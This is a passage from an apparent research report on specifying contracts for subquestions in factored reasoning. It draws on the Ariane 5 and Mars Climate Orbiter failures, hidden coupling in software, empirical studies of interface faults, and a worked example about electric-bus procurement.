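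When the conversion failed, the unit shut down its own processor, as its specification required for any such error. The people who wrote that requirement were thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a backup is a sensible response. But the backup ran the same software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer. This was the kind of warning Hoare had hoped a machine would give when it had to abandon a calculation, but the main computer processed it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

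The unit's supplier had followed its specification, so the loss was an integration failure.

### Would a written contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, blamed the loss on reusing software without a precise specification attached to it. The limit on horizontal bias, they wrote, was in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They proposed a precondition on the conversion,

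horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias,

and thought that with such contracts the engineers would probably have avoided the crash. Automatic checks of the precondition might have caught the error during testing. Checks during the flight were less promising, since the engineers would probably have turned them off to save computing time. Jézéquel and Meyer put most weight on review. Any competent quality team would have checked that every call satisfied the precondition, and would have seen at once that Ariane 5 did not.

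Ken Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disagreed. He had worked on flight-control software for aircraft including the F-16 and F-22. For the review to succeed, he argued, somebody would have had to write the precondition, although the Ariane engineers had already concluded that an excessive value was improbable. They would also have had to write it correctly, which Jézéquel and Meyer had not done. Their example takes an integer as its input, but the Ariane software failed while converting a floating-point number to an integer, so the failure would have come before the check. Their precondition also has no lower limit, and a large negative number would have caused the same failure.

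The right people would then have had to read it. The fault was in how the unit would behave inside a new rocket, and a different company was responsible for the rocket as a whole. Garlington suspected that the senior engineers who understood the whole system would rather read English documents than code. Reviewers would also have needed Ariane 5's trajectory to work out how large the horizontal bias could become, but the partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification. Garlington thought a reviewer with a long list of assertions to check was unlikely to reopen a decision that everyone had accepted and that the reviewer might even have made.

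Garlington also argued that contracts can do harm in this kind of system. Writing and reviewing assertions takes time from other safety work. If engineers test a program with its checks on and fly it with them off, they have tested a different program, with different timing. He had documented compilers that produced correct code with such checks on and incorrect code with them off. An integrated test of the real unit on the real trajectory would have exposed the fault without any change to the code.

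In a reply he published with other people's comments, Jézéquel conceded much of the argument. He wrote that contracts are neither sufficient to prevent such a failure nor strictly necessary, but that it is necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context. Robert Dewar, an advocate of Ada, the language of the Ariane software, wrote in the same collection that complete interfaces are a good idea but that the case for Eiffel as the remedy was "entirely unconvincing". Wes Groleau, another engineer, would have accepted "might have" in place of "probably", and he expected any list of a design's restrictions to be incomplete.

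Garlington makes the stronger argument about probability. Too many steps had to go right, and reviewers at the supplier would have lacked the trajectory even if they had carried out every other step perfectly. But the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board supports a more modest version of Jézéquel and Meyer's claim. It noted that the unit's specification did not list the restrictions on use that its implementation imposed, and concluded that such a list would have revealed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory. The list could be in plain English, but it would have to reach someone who knew how fast the new rocket would fly, and that person would have to compare the speed with the listed limit.

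### Mars Climate Orbiter and a specification nobody used

NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 because of a mistake in units, although its engineers had a written contract that specified them. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. After each firing, software on the ground calculated the thrusters' impulse (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the file to work out how the firings had changed the spacecraft's course. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), an interface specification defined the file's format and required newton-seconds, but the software wrote the impulse in pound-seconds.

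A pound of force is 4.45 newtons. If a firing had an impulse of 10 pound-seconds, the file contained the number 10, and the navigators' software treated it as 10 newton-seconds instead of 44.5. It therefore underestimated the impulse of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The signature didn't expose the error because the value had the same type in either unit. The software on the spacecraft made the same kind of calculation in the right units.

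During the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because they contained formatting errors and incorrect data about the spacecraft's orientation. Fixing these took until April 1999. Within a week of using the corrected files, the team could see that something was wrong with how the files represented the firings. The formatting errors had been conspicuous enough to keep the navigators from using the files, but the software could process a value in the wrong unit like any other.

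The remaining error was hard to measure from Earth. Navigators measured the spacecraft's speed by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the observer, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators had expected. The spacecraft made its own independent calculations of the velocity changes and transmitted them to Earth, but the navigation team did not know this until long after launch. NASA's board thought an early comparison of these figures with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem. When the team did find conflicts in the data, it discussed them by email instead of filing formal reports, which someone would have had to resolve.

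The navigators had aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Calculations after the loss put it at 57 kilometres, and the team had considered 80 kilometres the lowest altitude the spacecraft could survive.

The specification was correct. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) reports that neither the programmers nor the testers properly used it to check that the software was compatible, and that the investigators found no evidence of a complete end-to-end test. A tester who calculated one firing by hand in newton-seconds and compared the result with the file would probably have seen the discrepancy. An early official statement, reproduced in SpaceRef's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, attributes the loss to the failure of NASA's checks to detect the error, not to the error itself.

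### Missing, unchecked and wrongly checked contracts

The two missions needed different fixes. Ariane's engineers never wrote the limit on horizontal bias into the interface, so even the most careful comparison of the unit with its specification would have found nothing wrong. On Mars Climate Orbiter, the programmers and testers were not using the specification they had, so a longer or clearer one would have made little difference. They needed a test that compared the file with the specification.

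Ariane 5 also had a fault that is easier to miss, because it can occur even in a rigorously tested project. The supplier had tested the inertial reference system against vibration, temperature and other environmental conditions more severely than Ariane 5 required, but had never run it through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. The engineers who simulated complete flights had planned to include the real units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because the units should already have been fully qualified by their own tests. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted the reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on separate tests or on past success with Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software in a simulation with the actual trajectory, and it failed just as it had in flight.

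Jézéquel and Meyer point out that the reasoning for leaving horizontal bias unprotected was correct for Ariane 4. The people who first checked it need not have been careless, but nobody checked it again after the conditions changed.

All three faults can occur when a splitter divides a question. The splitter may never have specified how many trains run each hour. The instructions may specify six while a worker assumes 12, and nobody checks the answer against the instructions. Or reviewers may have tested a ridership forecast carefully against last year's figures, before a competing bus route opened. In the last two cases, anyone with the contract knows to compare the worker's assumption with the instructions, or the conditions of the old test with today's. In the first case, the contract has no clause to check against, so the splitter has to think of the train frequency before the work begins.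 Even then, the splitter may leave it out. The Ariane engineers had analysed the dangerous conversion, but they left its limit out of the interface because they were confident that the rocket would never reach it.

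## Hidden coupling: dependencies that no interface states

Hidden coupling is a dependency between parts that is missing from every declared interface. For example, Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's software and depended on a limit that the engineers had left out of the software's interface.

Suppose module *B* uses module *A* through an interface. *B* has a hidden coupling to *A* if two versions of *A* could both fully satisfy the interface, yet *B* would produce the right result with one and a wrong result with the other.

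In the payroll program, the interface specified only "hours". One version of the hours module might report seven and a half hours as 7.5 and another as 7.30. Both satisfy the interface, but the pay is right only with 7.5, so the coupling is hidden. If the interface requires decimal hours, the pay calculation depends on the format just as much, but the coupling is now declared, and every version that satisfies the interface will work. A team that reports 7.30 anyway violates the interface. If the pay team multiplies by the wrong hourly rate, the error is inside the pay module, and the pay will be wrong whatever the hours module reports.

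These faults need different checks. The pay team can find its wrong rate with a local check, and anyone who compares the hours module with the contract can find the 7.30. A program with a hidden coupling can pass both checks. Meyer's rule cannot assign blame either, because neither side broke a written condition. The program can also run for years without failing if it happens to contain the version that works.

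### Forms of hidden coupling

Modules can depend on a shared format or convention without communicating. Koppel and Jackson (2020) quote an example from a textbook by John Ousterhout, in which every page of a website specifies its own background. No page needs to refer to any other, but they all depend on each other because a designer who changes one background must change the rest to keep the site uniform.

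Hidden dependencies can also involve order and timing. A payroll program might start loading new tax rates at one in the morning and start calculating pay at two. Nobody writes down that the loading has to finish first, because it normally takes ten minutes. One night it takes 70 minutes, and the program calculates some employees' pay at the old rates.

Modules may also compete for a resource. Two modules that each need 60% of a computer's memory pass their tests when run separately, but they can't run together. Similarly, when people answer separate questions about a transit line, one may put a bus depot on a vacant site where another plans to store trains.

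Programmers often rely on behaviour that nobody promised. Suppose a module happens to return the list of employees in alphabetical order. The programmer who prints the payslips needs that order, sees that the list is already sorted, and doesn't sort it herself. Her code will go wrong if the order changes. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever you promise in the contract, which is now known as Hyrum's law. Observable behaviour includes speed and the wording of error messages, so even an improvement can break somebody's program.

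Strictly speaking, the payslip programmer made a mistake, but no test with the current list module will reveal it. The designers of the programming language Go dealt with a similar problem in maps, which are tables of keys and values. Go promises no particular order for a map's entries, so the designers deliberately made programs go through them in an unpredictable order. Anyone who relies on the order is likely to discover the mistake early.

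Finally, a property of the whole need not follow from the same property in each part. Security is a good example. Suppose that one module encrypts a message *m*, a string of zeros and ones, with a random key *k* of the same length:

*c* = *m* XOR *k*.

Someone who intercepts *c* learns nothing about *m* except its length, because every message of that length would produce *c* under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. Another team encrypts a message *m*′ in the same way, and a shared key store gives both modules the same *k*. Each module alone still keeps its message secret. But an eavesdropper with both encrypted messages can calculate

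*c* XOR *c*′ = *m* XOR *m*′,

because the two copies of the key cancel out. If she knows one message, she can now read the other. Both teams asked for a random key, and both received one, but neither contract required that nobody else have it.

### Coupling scales and connascence

Wayne Stevens, Glenford Myers and Larry Constantine made coupling a standard idea in software design with their article *Structured Design* (1974). They judged a connection between modules by how complicated it was, whether it referred to a module as a whole or to something inside it, and what kind of information it carried. Textbooks later turned this into a scale. The worst is content coupling, where one module uses or changes another's internals. Next comes common coupling, where several modules share the same data, then control coupling, where one module controls what another does, and stamp coupling, where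 a module passes a whole record when the other needs only part of it. The mildest is data coupling, where a module passes only the values the other needs.

Common coupling ranks badly partly because the number of possible interactions grows so fast. If *m* modules can all read and change *n* shared values, an error can pass from any module to any other through any value, which makes

*n* × *m* × (*m* − 1)

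possible routes. With ten modules and 20 values there are 1,800.

The scale ranks connections by their form, regardless of whether anyone has declared them. The payroll program's 7.30 is a single number that one module passes to another, so it counts as data coupling, but it still results in the wrong pay. A large shared table ranks much worse, even if every team has an accurate description of it.

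In the 1990s Meilir Page-Jones, a software consultant, proposed a broader idea called connascence, from the Latin for "born together". Two pieces of a program are connascent if, to keep the program correct, some change to one would require changing the other, or some change would require changing both together. This covers the web pages, which never exchange data. Some kinds of connascence are visible in the code, such as agreement on a name, a type, the meaning of a value or the position of items in a list. Others appear only when the program runs, such as agreement on the order of execution, on timing or on related values. Page-Jones also included cases where two things must differ.

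| Hidden dependency | Place on the coupling scale | What has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| 7.30 read as a decimal | Data | Meaning |
| Tax rates that must load before pay is calculated | None | Execution order and timing |
| Two modules that each need 60% of the memory | None, unless memory counts as shared data | Values, which must total 100% or less |
| Payslips that rely on an alphabetical list | Data or stamp | Position |
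| Two messages encrypted with one key | Common, through the key store | Nothing: the keys must differ |

Page-Jones advised designers to minimize connascence between modules and keep the rest inside them. His categories are a useful checklist, but they don't distinguish declared dependencies from undeclared ones. For example, renaming a function means changing every caller. A compiler will usually find the callers that still use the old name, but no comparable tool finds people who assume that a list is alphabetical.

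### A cache and a bulk update

*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), a benchmark paper on AI agents that write code in parallel, gives a small example. A service keeps prices in a database. One function, get_price, reads a price from it, and another, update_price, writes a new one. Two workers start from this code and can't see each other's changes.

Worker A adds a cache, a store of prices the program has already looked up, to make reading faster. If a price is in the cache, get_price returns it from there. Otherwise it reads the database and puts a copy in the cache. Worker A also changes update_price so that it removes the old copy from the cache whenever it writes a new price. Worker B adds a function, bulk_update, that writes many prices directly to the database at once.

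Suppose that item x costs 100 and somebody reads its price, lowers it to 80 and reads it again.

| Step | Only the cache added | Only the bulk update added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the price | 100, and the cache keeps a copy | 100 | 100, and the cache keeps a copy |
| Lower it to 80 | update_price changes the database and removes the copy | bulk_update changes the database | bulk_update changes the database but leaves the copy |
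| Read it again | 80 | 80 | 100 |

Each worker's version returns the correct answer, 80. The version-control system combines the two sets of changes without reporting a conflict, because the workers edited different lines. But the merged program returns 100 until something removes the copy.

Worker A's design depends on an invariant: for every item *k* in the cache,

cache[*k*] = database[*k*].

Every function that Worker A could see preserves the invariant that cached prices match the database. When get_price adds a copy to the cache, the copy matches the database, and update_price removes any copy that would no longer match. The invariant therefore holds as long as every change to the database goes through update_price, but Worker B's function changes the database without calling it. Worker B had no invariant to preserve, because the original program had no cache.

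The fault is easy to repair once found. Worker B's function could call update_price for each item, or remove the old copies itself. But a test of the merged program can easily miss the fault. If the test runs the bulk update before anything has read the price, the cache is still empty, so get_price goes to the database and correctly returns 80. The test exposes the fault only if it reads the price both before and after the update. A tester who knows about both changes might think to do this, but one who knows about only one of them has little reason to.

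A rule that everyone must change prices through update_price would have prevented the failure if Worker B had received it before starting. But the rule served no purpose until Worker A decided to add a cache.

### What happened in human teams

Interfaces caused many of the faults that researchers found in large software projects. Perry and Evangelist, in *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults*, analysed a large system whose programmers were still extending it. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports that interface faults made up 68% of the total in that system, and that they were the largest class, at 39%, in an earlier study by Basili and Perricone. The percentages depend on what counts as an interface fault, and Perry and Stieg thought that some earlier classifications had been too narrow. The percentages also don't separate hidden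 coupling from violated contracts, so they can't show how many of the faults a fuller interface would have prevented.

Perry and Stieg surveyed developers at AT&T about the problems that testers had reported in one release of a system with more than a million lines of code. Nearly 16% of the reports were not faults but misunderstandings of an interface or of what the system was supposed to do, which Perry and Stieg attributed largely to informal and out-of-date documentation. Testers found most of the requirements, design and coding faults by running the entire system, and the next largest share by testing isolated portions. This would make sense if many faults depended on how the parts fit together, but the testers were also looking hardest when they tested the entire system. About a third of the developers didn't reply, and the managers had ruled out checking the answers for accuracy.

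Interfaces omit undeclared dependencies, so many researchers who want to measure them look at the history of the code. If programmers repeatedly change two files as part of the same piece of work, these researchers say the files have a logical dependency, whether or not either file mentions the other. Oliva, Santana and colleagues, in *Towards a Classification of Logical Dependencies Origins*, measure its strength as a conditional probability. If one file changes five times and a second file changes with it four of those times, a programmer who edits the first has an 80% chance of needing to edit the second. If the second file changes ten times in all, the chance in the other direction is only 40%.

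Logical dependencies predict faults better than syntactic ones, which are visible in the code. *Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues, 2009) compared several kinds of dependency in projects at two companies, covering 154 developers and eight years of work in total. Files with more dependencies of any kind were more likely to contain faults that customers reported. Logical dependencies explained most of the variation, and syntactic ones mattered less than the way work passed between developers.

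Cataldo and Herbsleb, in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, then asked whether the people who worked on linked files could talk to each other. They studied a data-storage system built by 114 developers in eight teams and an embedded system for vehicles built by 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India. In both projects, each component belonged to a single team.

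Cataldo and Herbsleb made one table, *TA*, of which developer had changed which file, and another, *TD*, of how often each pair of files had changed together. Multiplying them shows whose work is interdependent:

*CR* = *TA* × *TD* × *TA*ᵀ,

where *TA*ᵀ is the first table with its rows and columns exchanged. If Anna changed only one file, Ben changed only another, and the two files had changed together three times, the entry for Anna and Ben is 3. The researchers then calculated congruence, the share of interdependent pairs who had a way to coordinate, such as belonging to the same team.

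In the storage project, team congruence ranged from 0.156 to 0.421. The estimated probability that a file would need repair because of a defect found after release was 18.6% lower at the top of this range than at the bottom. Defects after release were rare in the vehicle project, so the researchers counted those from integration and system testing instead. Congruence there ranged much more widely, from 0.009 to 0.891, but the corresponding reduction was only 7.6%. The analysis allowed for differences such as file size, but these are still correlations, and teams that coordinate well may have other advantages.

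Even at the top of the range in the storage project, most of the interdependent pairs were in different teams, so dividing the system into components had not kept the dependencies inside them. Files had fewer failures when the developers concerned had discussed the work in chat rooms or in the request-tracking system. Workers in factored reasoning usually have no such channel.

Files changed in the same piece of work do not always depend on each other. In a Java project that Oliva and colleagues examined by hand, some files had changed together only because somebody had edited the software licence. Declared links can also mislead. In *Software Change Dynamics*, Geipel and Schweitzer (2009) found that in most of the 35 large Java projects they examined, more than half of the dependencies between classes, the units of a Java program, never played a part in spreading a change. A list of declared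 links can therefore include many that rarely matter and omit some that do.

Interfaces can also discourage people from looking for what is missing. Cataldo and Herbsleb cite several studies in which teams with modular designs assumed "an exaggerated degree of independence" and had more trouble at integration. In a field study, *Sometimes You Need to See through Walls*, de Souza, Redmiles and colleagues (2004) found that application programming interfaces (APIs), the functions that one team offers to others, worked well as contracts but hindered collaboration between teams by hiding information they needed. In a later study of two development teams, de Souza and Redmiles (2009) found that APIs helped developers communicate by giving them something specific to discuss, but also set limits on what they should discuss. Developers can therefore easily fail to discuss a dependency that the API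 omits.

### When later information overturns a conclusion

In *Revisiting Information Hiding* (2011), Klaus Ostermann, Paolo Giarrusso, Christian Kästner and Tillmann Rendel argue that the usual idea of modularity, including information hiding, comes from classical logic and doesn't meet the needs of people who build large systems. They encourage researchers to look for kinds of modularity based on other logics.

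Classical logic is monotonic, which means that new premises never invalidate an old conclusion. If Γ is a set of premises from which φ follows, and Δ is any further set, then

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ, Δ ⊢ φ,

where ⊢ means "proves". This is what makes it safe to hide information. If a programmer can prove that her module works from the interfaces alone, then she can ignore everything behind them, because no hidden detail that is consistent with those interfaces can undo the proof.

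In much ordinary reasoning, new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will reasonably conclude that Tweety can fly, and will withdraw the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logics that allow this are called nonmonotonic. They let people draw conclusions by default when they have no information to the contrary.

The bulk update changes the database and get_price reads the database, so Worker B concluded that readers would see the new price. This relied on a default assumption that nothing keeps an old copy, and nothing in the code that Worker B could see kept one. The cache was new information that overturned the conclusion.

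One remedy is to turn the default into a premise, as in "if nothing keeps copies of prices, readers will see the new price." That statement is still true after Worker A adds the cache, so the reasoning is monotonic again. But the statement alone doesn't guarantee that readers will see the new price, so somebody has to check the condition. It is also hard to know which conditions to list, since the conclusion also depends on no other program changing the database in the meantime, and on many other things nobody would think to mention. The alternative is to keep the default and accept that someone may have to withdraw the conclusion, which requires the new information to reach a person who knows which conclusions relied on the default.

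Ostermann and colleagues make a conceptual argument, so it doesn't show how often defaults fail in practice. But it suggests that some questions are much safer to split than others. A worker who correctly proves a mathematical lemma has finished, because nothing another worker discovers can make the proof wrong. Ought's film reviews are at the other extreme, because a judge who saw only the quotations about the activists could have reasoned perfectly and still have needed to change the answer. Most questions about transit lines, or about whether an AI system is safe, are more like the film reviews. A worker's answer to one of them is provisional as long as other workers may know something that would change it.

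## What a contract for a subquestion would contain

A worker whose answer depends on certain conditions needs somewhere to write them down, and factored reasoning often provides no such place. In the code for *Recursive amplification*, a chapter of Ought's 2022 tutorial, questions and answers are strings of text. The program pastes the subanswers above the parent question as "relevant background information" and asks a language model to continue. Some newer systems work similarly. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents, describes the interface between a delegating agent and the agent that receives the task as fundamentally a prompt, so the result depends on how well the delegating agent words the task.

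Suppose a city is deciding whether to replace its 200 diesel buses with electric ones. (The figures here are fictional.) The splitter sends out four subquestions: what the electric buses would cost, whether they could run the current timetable, what their electricity would cost, and how much cleaner the air would be. The pricing worker multiplies 200 by $800,000 and answers $160 million. The timetable worker finds that electric buses can run the timetable, but the city would need 230 of them because they have a shorter range. Both answers are correct, but 230 buses cost $184 million, so a splitter who records only "$160 million" and "the timetable is feasible" underestimates the price by $24 million.

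### Seven fields

The form below adapts software contracts to questions. It is original to this report, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The middle column shows the entries for the pricing worker.

| Field | Entry for the pricing worker | Software notion |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | What would the city pay for *N* electric buses? | A function's name and stated purpose |
| Values received from other answers | *N*, the number of buses, and the answer it comes from | Inputs |
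| Assumptions the worker may make | Standard single-deck buses, in one order, for delivery in 2028 | Precondition |
| Form and units | One number, in US dollars | Output type, with units added |
| Guarantee | Within 5% of the true price of the buses and their delivery | Postcondition |
| Range | Orders of 150 to 250 buses | Limits on the inputs, also part of the precondition |
| Who must be told if an assumption changes | The splitter, and the worker who adds up the costs | A record of which parts depend on this one |

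If *A* stands for the permitted assumptions and *C* for the worker's answer, the contract is roughly a Hoare triple:

{*A* and 150 ≤ *N* ≤ 250} *price the order* {*C* is within 5% of the true price}.

A software precondition would cover both the assumptions and the range, but the form separates them because people check them differently. Anyone can check the range by comparing 230 with the limits of 150 and 250, but to check the assumption that a manufacturer can deliver in 2028, somebody has to ask the manufacturer.

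The splitter can write most of the form before the work begins. A worker who later needs another assumption should propose it to the splitter, following Meyer's rule against hidden clauses.

The form could easily become too long, or repeat Parnas's mistake of specifying too much. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that hand some of their decisions to language models, contains a test that would help. A condition belongs in a contract only if a concrete example shows what would go wrong without it, if it rules out no legitimate way of doing the job, and if the other conditions don't already imply it. "The price excludes chargers" passes, because without it two workers might both count the chargers. "Use the manufacturer's 2026 catalogue" fails, because a recent quotation would do just as well.

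The splitter can sometimes calculate what a worker has to guarantee. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) describes software that takes the requirement for a whole robotic system and the contracts of the parts already fixed, and derives the contract for the part it will delegate. This operation is called the quotient. In the bus example, if the council can spend at most $200 million and a supplier has quoted $30 million for chargers, the buses can cost at most $170 million. This limit helps determine how accurate the pricing has to be. With a 5% margin of error, an answer of $160 million means the true price is at most about $168 million, which the city can afford, and an answer of $184 million means it is at least about $175 million, which the city can't afford. However, the robot's requirements are formulas, and few of a council's requirements are as exact as its budget.

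Several published schemes for delegating work to AI agents contain some of the same fields. Anthropic, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, recommends giving each agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. *EffGen* (2026) records each subtask's description, prerequisite subtasks and expected output, along with administrative details such as priority. In *Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), a contract consists of a role's name, the documents it needs and the documents it must produce. An agent that reviews code can satisfy such a contract by producing a review log, even a bad one. *Agent Contracts* (2026) adds a minimum quality, and its example requires a reviewing agent to identify 80% of the issues correctly, which nobody can check without knowing what all the issues are.

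*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes the most elaborate terms. Its specifications define roles, resource limits, how often the worker reports progress and which certificates the worker must hold, and its contracts allow renegotiation after unforeseen events. These terms mostly concern the working arrangement. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, comes closest to covering the assumptions behind an answer. It recommends attaching each assumption to the claims it supports, so that people can challenge, monitor and withdraw the assumption. For example, a test result should be reported with what the test did not cover.

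### Three dependencies in the bus question

The splitter finds the correct fleet size while filling in the pricing contract, because the second field requires *N* and the answer it comes from. *N* should come from the timetable answer, which makes it 230 and the price $184 million. The only source for 200 is the number of diesel buses the city runs now, which is a count of the wrong vehicles. A hurried splitter could still write "200, from the root question", but anyone who read the contract could then object.

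The second dependency concerns when the buses charge. The timetable contract assumes that buses can return to the depot to charge in the middle of the day, because otherwise 230 would be too few. The electricity contract assumes that all the buses charge overnight, when power costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour instead of 25. Both workers have declared their assumptions, but only someone who compares the two contracts will see the conflict. Suppose that the fleet uses 60,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Overnight charging costs $6,000, but if the buses take a third of their power in the daytime, the cost is

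40,000 × $0.10 + 20,000 × $0.25 = $9,000.

The difference is about $1.1 million a year. The splitter can ask for a new electricity estimate, or ask how many buses the city would need if they charged only overnight. Charging only overnight would also change the purchase price.

Neither contract mentions the depot's connection to the electricity grid, which can supply only 3 megawatts. Charging the whole fleet in eight hours overnight would take

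60,000 ÷ 8 = 7,500 kilowatts,

or 7.5 megawatts. Even if the buses took a third of their power in the daytime, the overnight charging would need 5 megawatts. Both workers took the supply for granted, and the quotation for the chargers covers the equipment but not the power. Since no subquestion is about the depot, the splitter could resolve every conflict between the contracts and still recommend a plan that the depot can't carry out. An engineer from the electricity company would probably ask about the connection at once, but nothing in the form would lead the splitter to consult one. Whether contracts written in advance expose many such dependencies in practice is a separate question.

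### Who must be told

The last field has no counterpart in Hoare's or Meyer's contracts, but some software tools do a similar job, including two mentioned in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026). Truth-maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, store the justification for each belief, and when an assumption changes, they revise the beliefs that depend on it. Adapton, a more recent tool, marks computed results as out of date when something they depend on changes.

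He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, apply the idea to conversations with language models. A model reads each remark, and a conventional program keeps a map of what every claim rests on. To find what a withdrawn assumption affects, the program starts with *X*₀, the claims that rest on it directly, and repeatedly computes

*X*ₖ₊₁ = *X*ₖ together with every claim that rests on something in *X*ₖ,

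until it finds nothing new. If the depot turns out to have no room for buses at midday, *X*₀ contains the fleet size of 230. *X*₁ adds the price of $184 million, the next round adds the total cost, and the one after that adds the recommendation. The estimate of how much cleaner the air would be is not on the list, so the worker who produced it can be left alone. The search takes less than a microsecond in a conversation of 2,000 turns.

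He and colleagues prove that this search finds exactly the claims with a recorded chain of support leading back to the assumption. If nobody recorded that an answer depends on something, the search will miss it. In the bus example, if the electricity company sent a letter about the 3-megawatt limit, the search would flag no answers, because no contract lists the grid connection.

In factored reasoning, the splitter has to maintain the map of who uses each answer, since the workers don't know. Workers must tell the splitter when an assumption fails.

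### What machines check in structured answers

Software can already check the form of an answer very well. Developers often require a language model to reply in JSON, a text format for labelled data, and to follow a schema that lists the required labels and the type of each value. But a reply can fit the schema and still be wrong. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a question, a schema and a text to answer from, such as an encyclopedia passage, a scanned document or a meeting transcript. Across all the texts, GPT-5.4 produced a valid reply 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct. The scoring was strict, with "United States" counting as wrong where the expected value was "American", and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. *The Constraint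 Tax* (2026) uses the term "wrong-valid-schema rate" for the share of replies that fit the schema but are wrong.

Checking units catches some further errors. Perrier (2025), in *Typed Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 write its solutions to school arithmetic problems as small programs in which each number has a unit, such as "count" or "usd". A checker rejects adding dollars to a count but accepts multiplying a count by dollars to get dollars. Of the 514 solutions that passed the strict version of the check, 91.6% were correct, compared with 42.4% of those that failed it. The other 43 passing solutions were wrong, and even the strict version tolerates unit errors in up to a fifth of the operations. Only 56% of the problems had any solution that passed.

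Such a checker would have found nothing wrong with the bus price. Both

200 [count] × 800,000 [usd] = 160,000,000 [usd]

and the same calculation with 230 are valid. The checker would also accept the sum of 230 buses and 40 chargers, since both are counts. More specific units, such as "electric buses needed for the present timetable", would exclude more mistakes, but somebody would have to think of them and every worker would have to use them in the same way.

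*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) controls how the work is divided by restricting a model that works recursively through long texts to a fixed set of tested operations. These split the text, process each part, filter the results and combine them. A person can then inspect how the parts were combined, and the number of calls to the model has a known limit. The model's conclusions about each part remain as uncertain as before. For the city, such a system could ensure that every worker's cost figure is included in the final sum, but not that all the figures refer to the same fleet.

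Programmers can also write checks on meaning. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes a layer that puts a contract around every call to a language model, with conditions on the type and content of inputs and outputs. If a reply fails a condition, the software tries to steer the model towards one that passes, though success is only probable. Any two agents that satisfy the same contract are interchangeable for the purposes of that contract, much as Hoare said of pieces of a program.

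The largest body of evidence on existing checks comes from Weng and colleagues, who examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. For each call, one AI agent described what it had to achieve, but not how the code did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to derive the contract the call needed. A third listed the conditions the code actually imposed, and a fourth compared them with the contract. Human reviewers checked either all the results or a sample. The researchers separated the agents because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook whatever the programmer overlooked.

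In 82% of the places, the code checked something both before and after the call, but only 5.3% met their whole contract. The 5.3% figure is strict because one unmet condition counts as failure, and other analysts might have derived slightly different contracts. But 63% of the individual conditions were also unmet or only partly met. Weng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to programs that check a reply's form but not whether its content is acceptable. STORM, a research assistant, prompts a model to judge whether a user's topic is appropriate and to answer "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so it approves the topic if the model answers "no" in lower case. Other conditions appear only in the instructions to the model. TradingAgents, a financial system, instructs its model to give at most eight market indicators with exact names,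 but its code checks neither the number nor the names.

These gaps matter more when no person reads the answers. In the same study, 71% of the outputs went only to the program or to other models, and STORM passed text from one model call to the next in chains of up to 12 steps. Most answers in a tree of subquestions likewise go only to another worker.

Contracts in ordinary language may be useful even though software can't enforce them directly. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an AI agent to use a package of written instructions. The agent can read the instructions itself, or pass the subtask to a subagent that sees only the instructions and the inputs it receives, and returns only its result. Human-written packages rarely specified inputs or outputs, and with these, reading the instructions worked at least as well as using a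 subagent for every model. Subagents did better with new packages that specified both. However, the new packages also contained step-by-step procedures drawn from successful attempts at the same tasks, so the contracts may not be the only reason for the difference.

One of these contracts specifies a security scanner's report and a severity filter as inputs, and a list of records with eight named fields as output. It resembles the question, input and output fields of the form above, but it doesn't specify how recent the scanner's data must be, a condition that belongs in an assumptions field.

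### How questions differ from programs

Subquestions have no compiler to catch mismatches, so the splitter has to find conflicts between contracts by reading them, and *n* contracts make

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

pairs. Five contracts make only 10 pairs, but 50 make 1,225. A language model could do the reading, but its report that two contracts agree is another answer that may be wrong.

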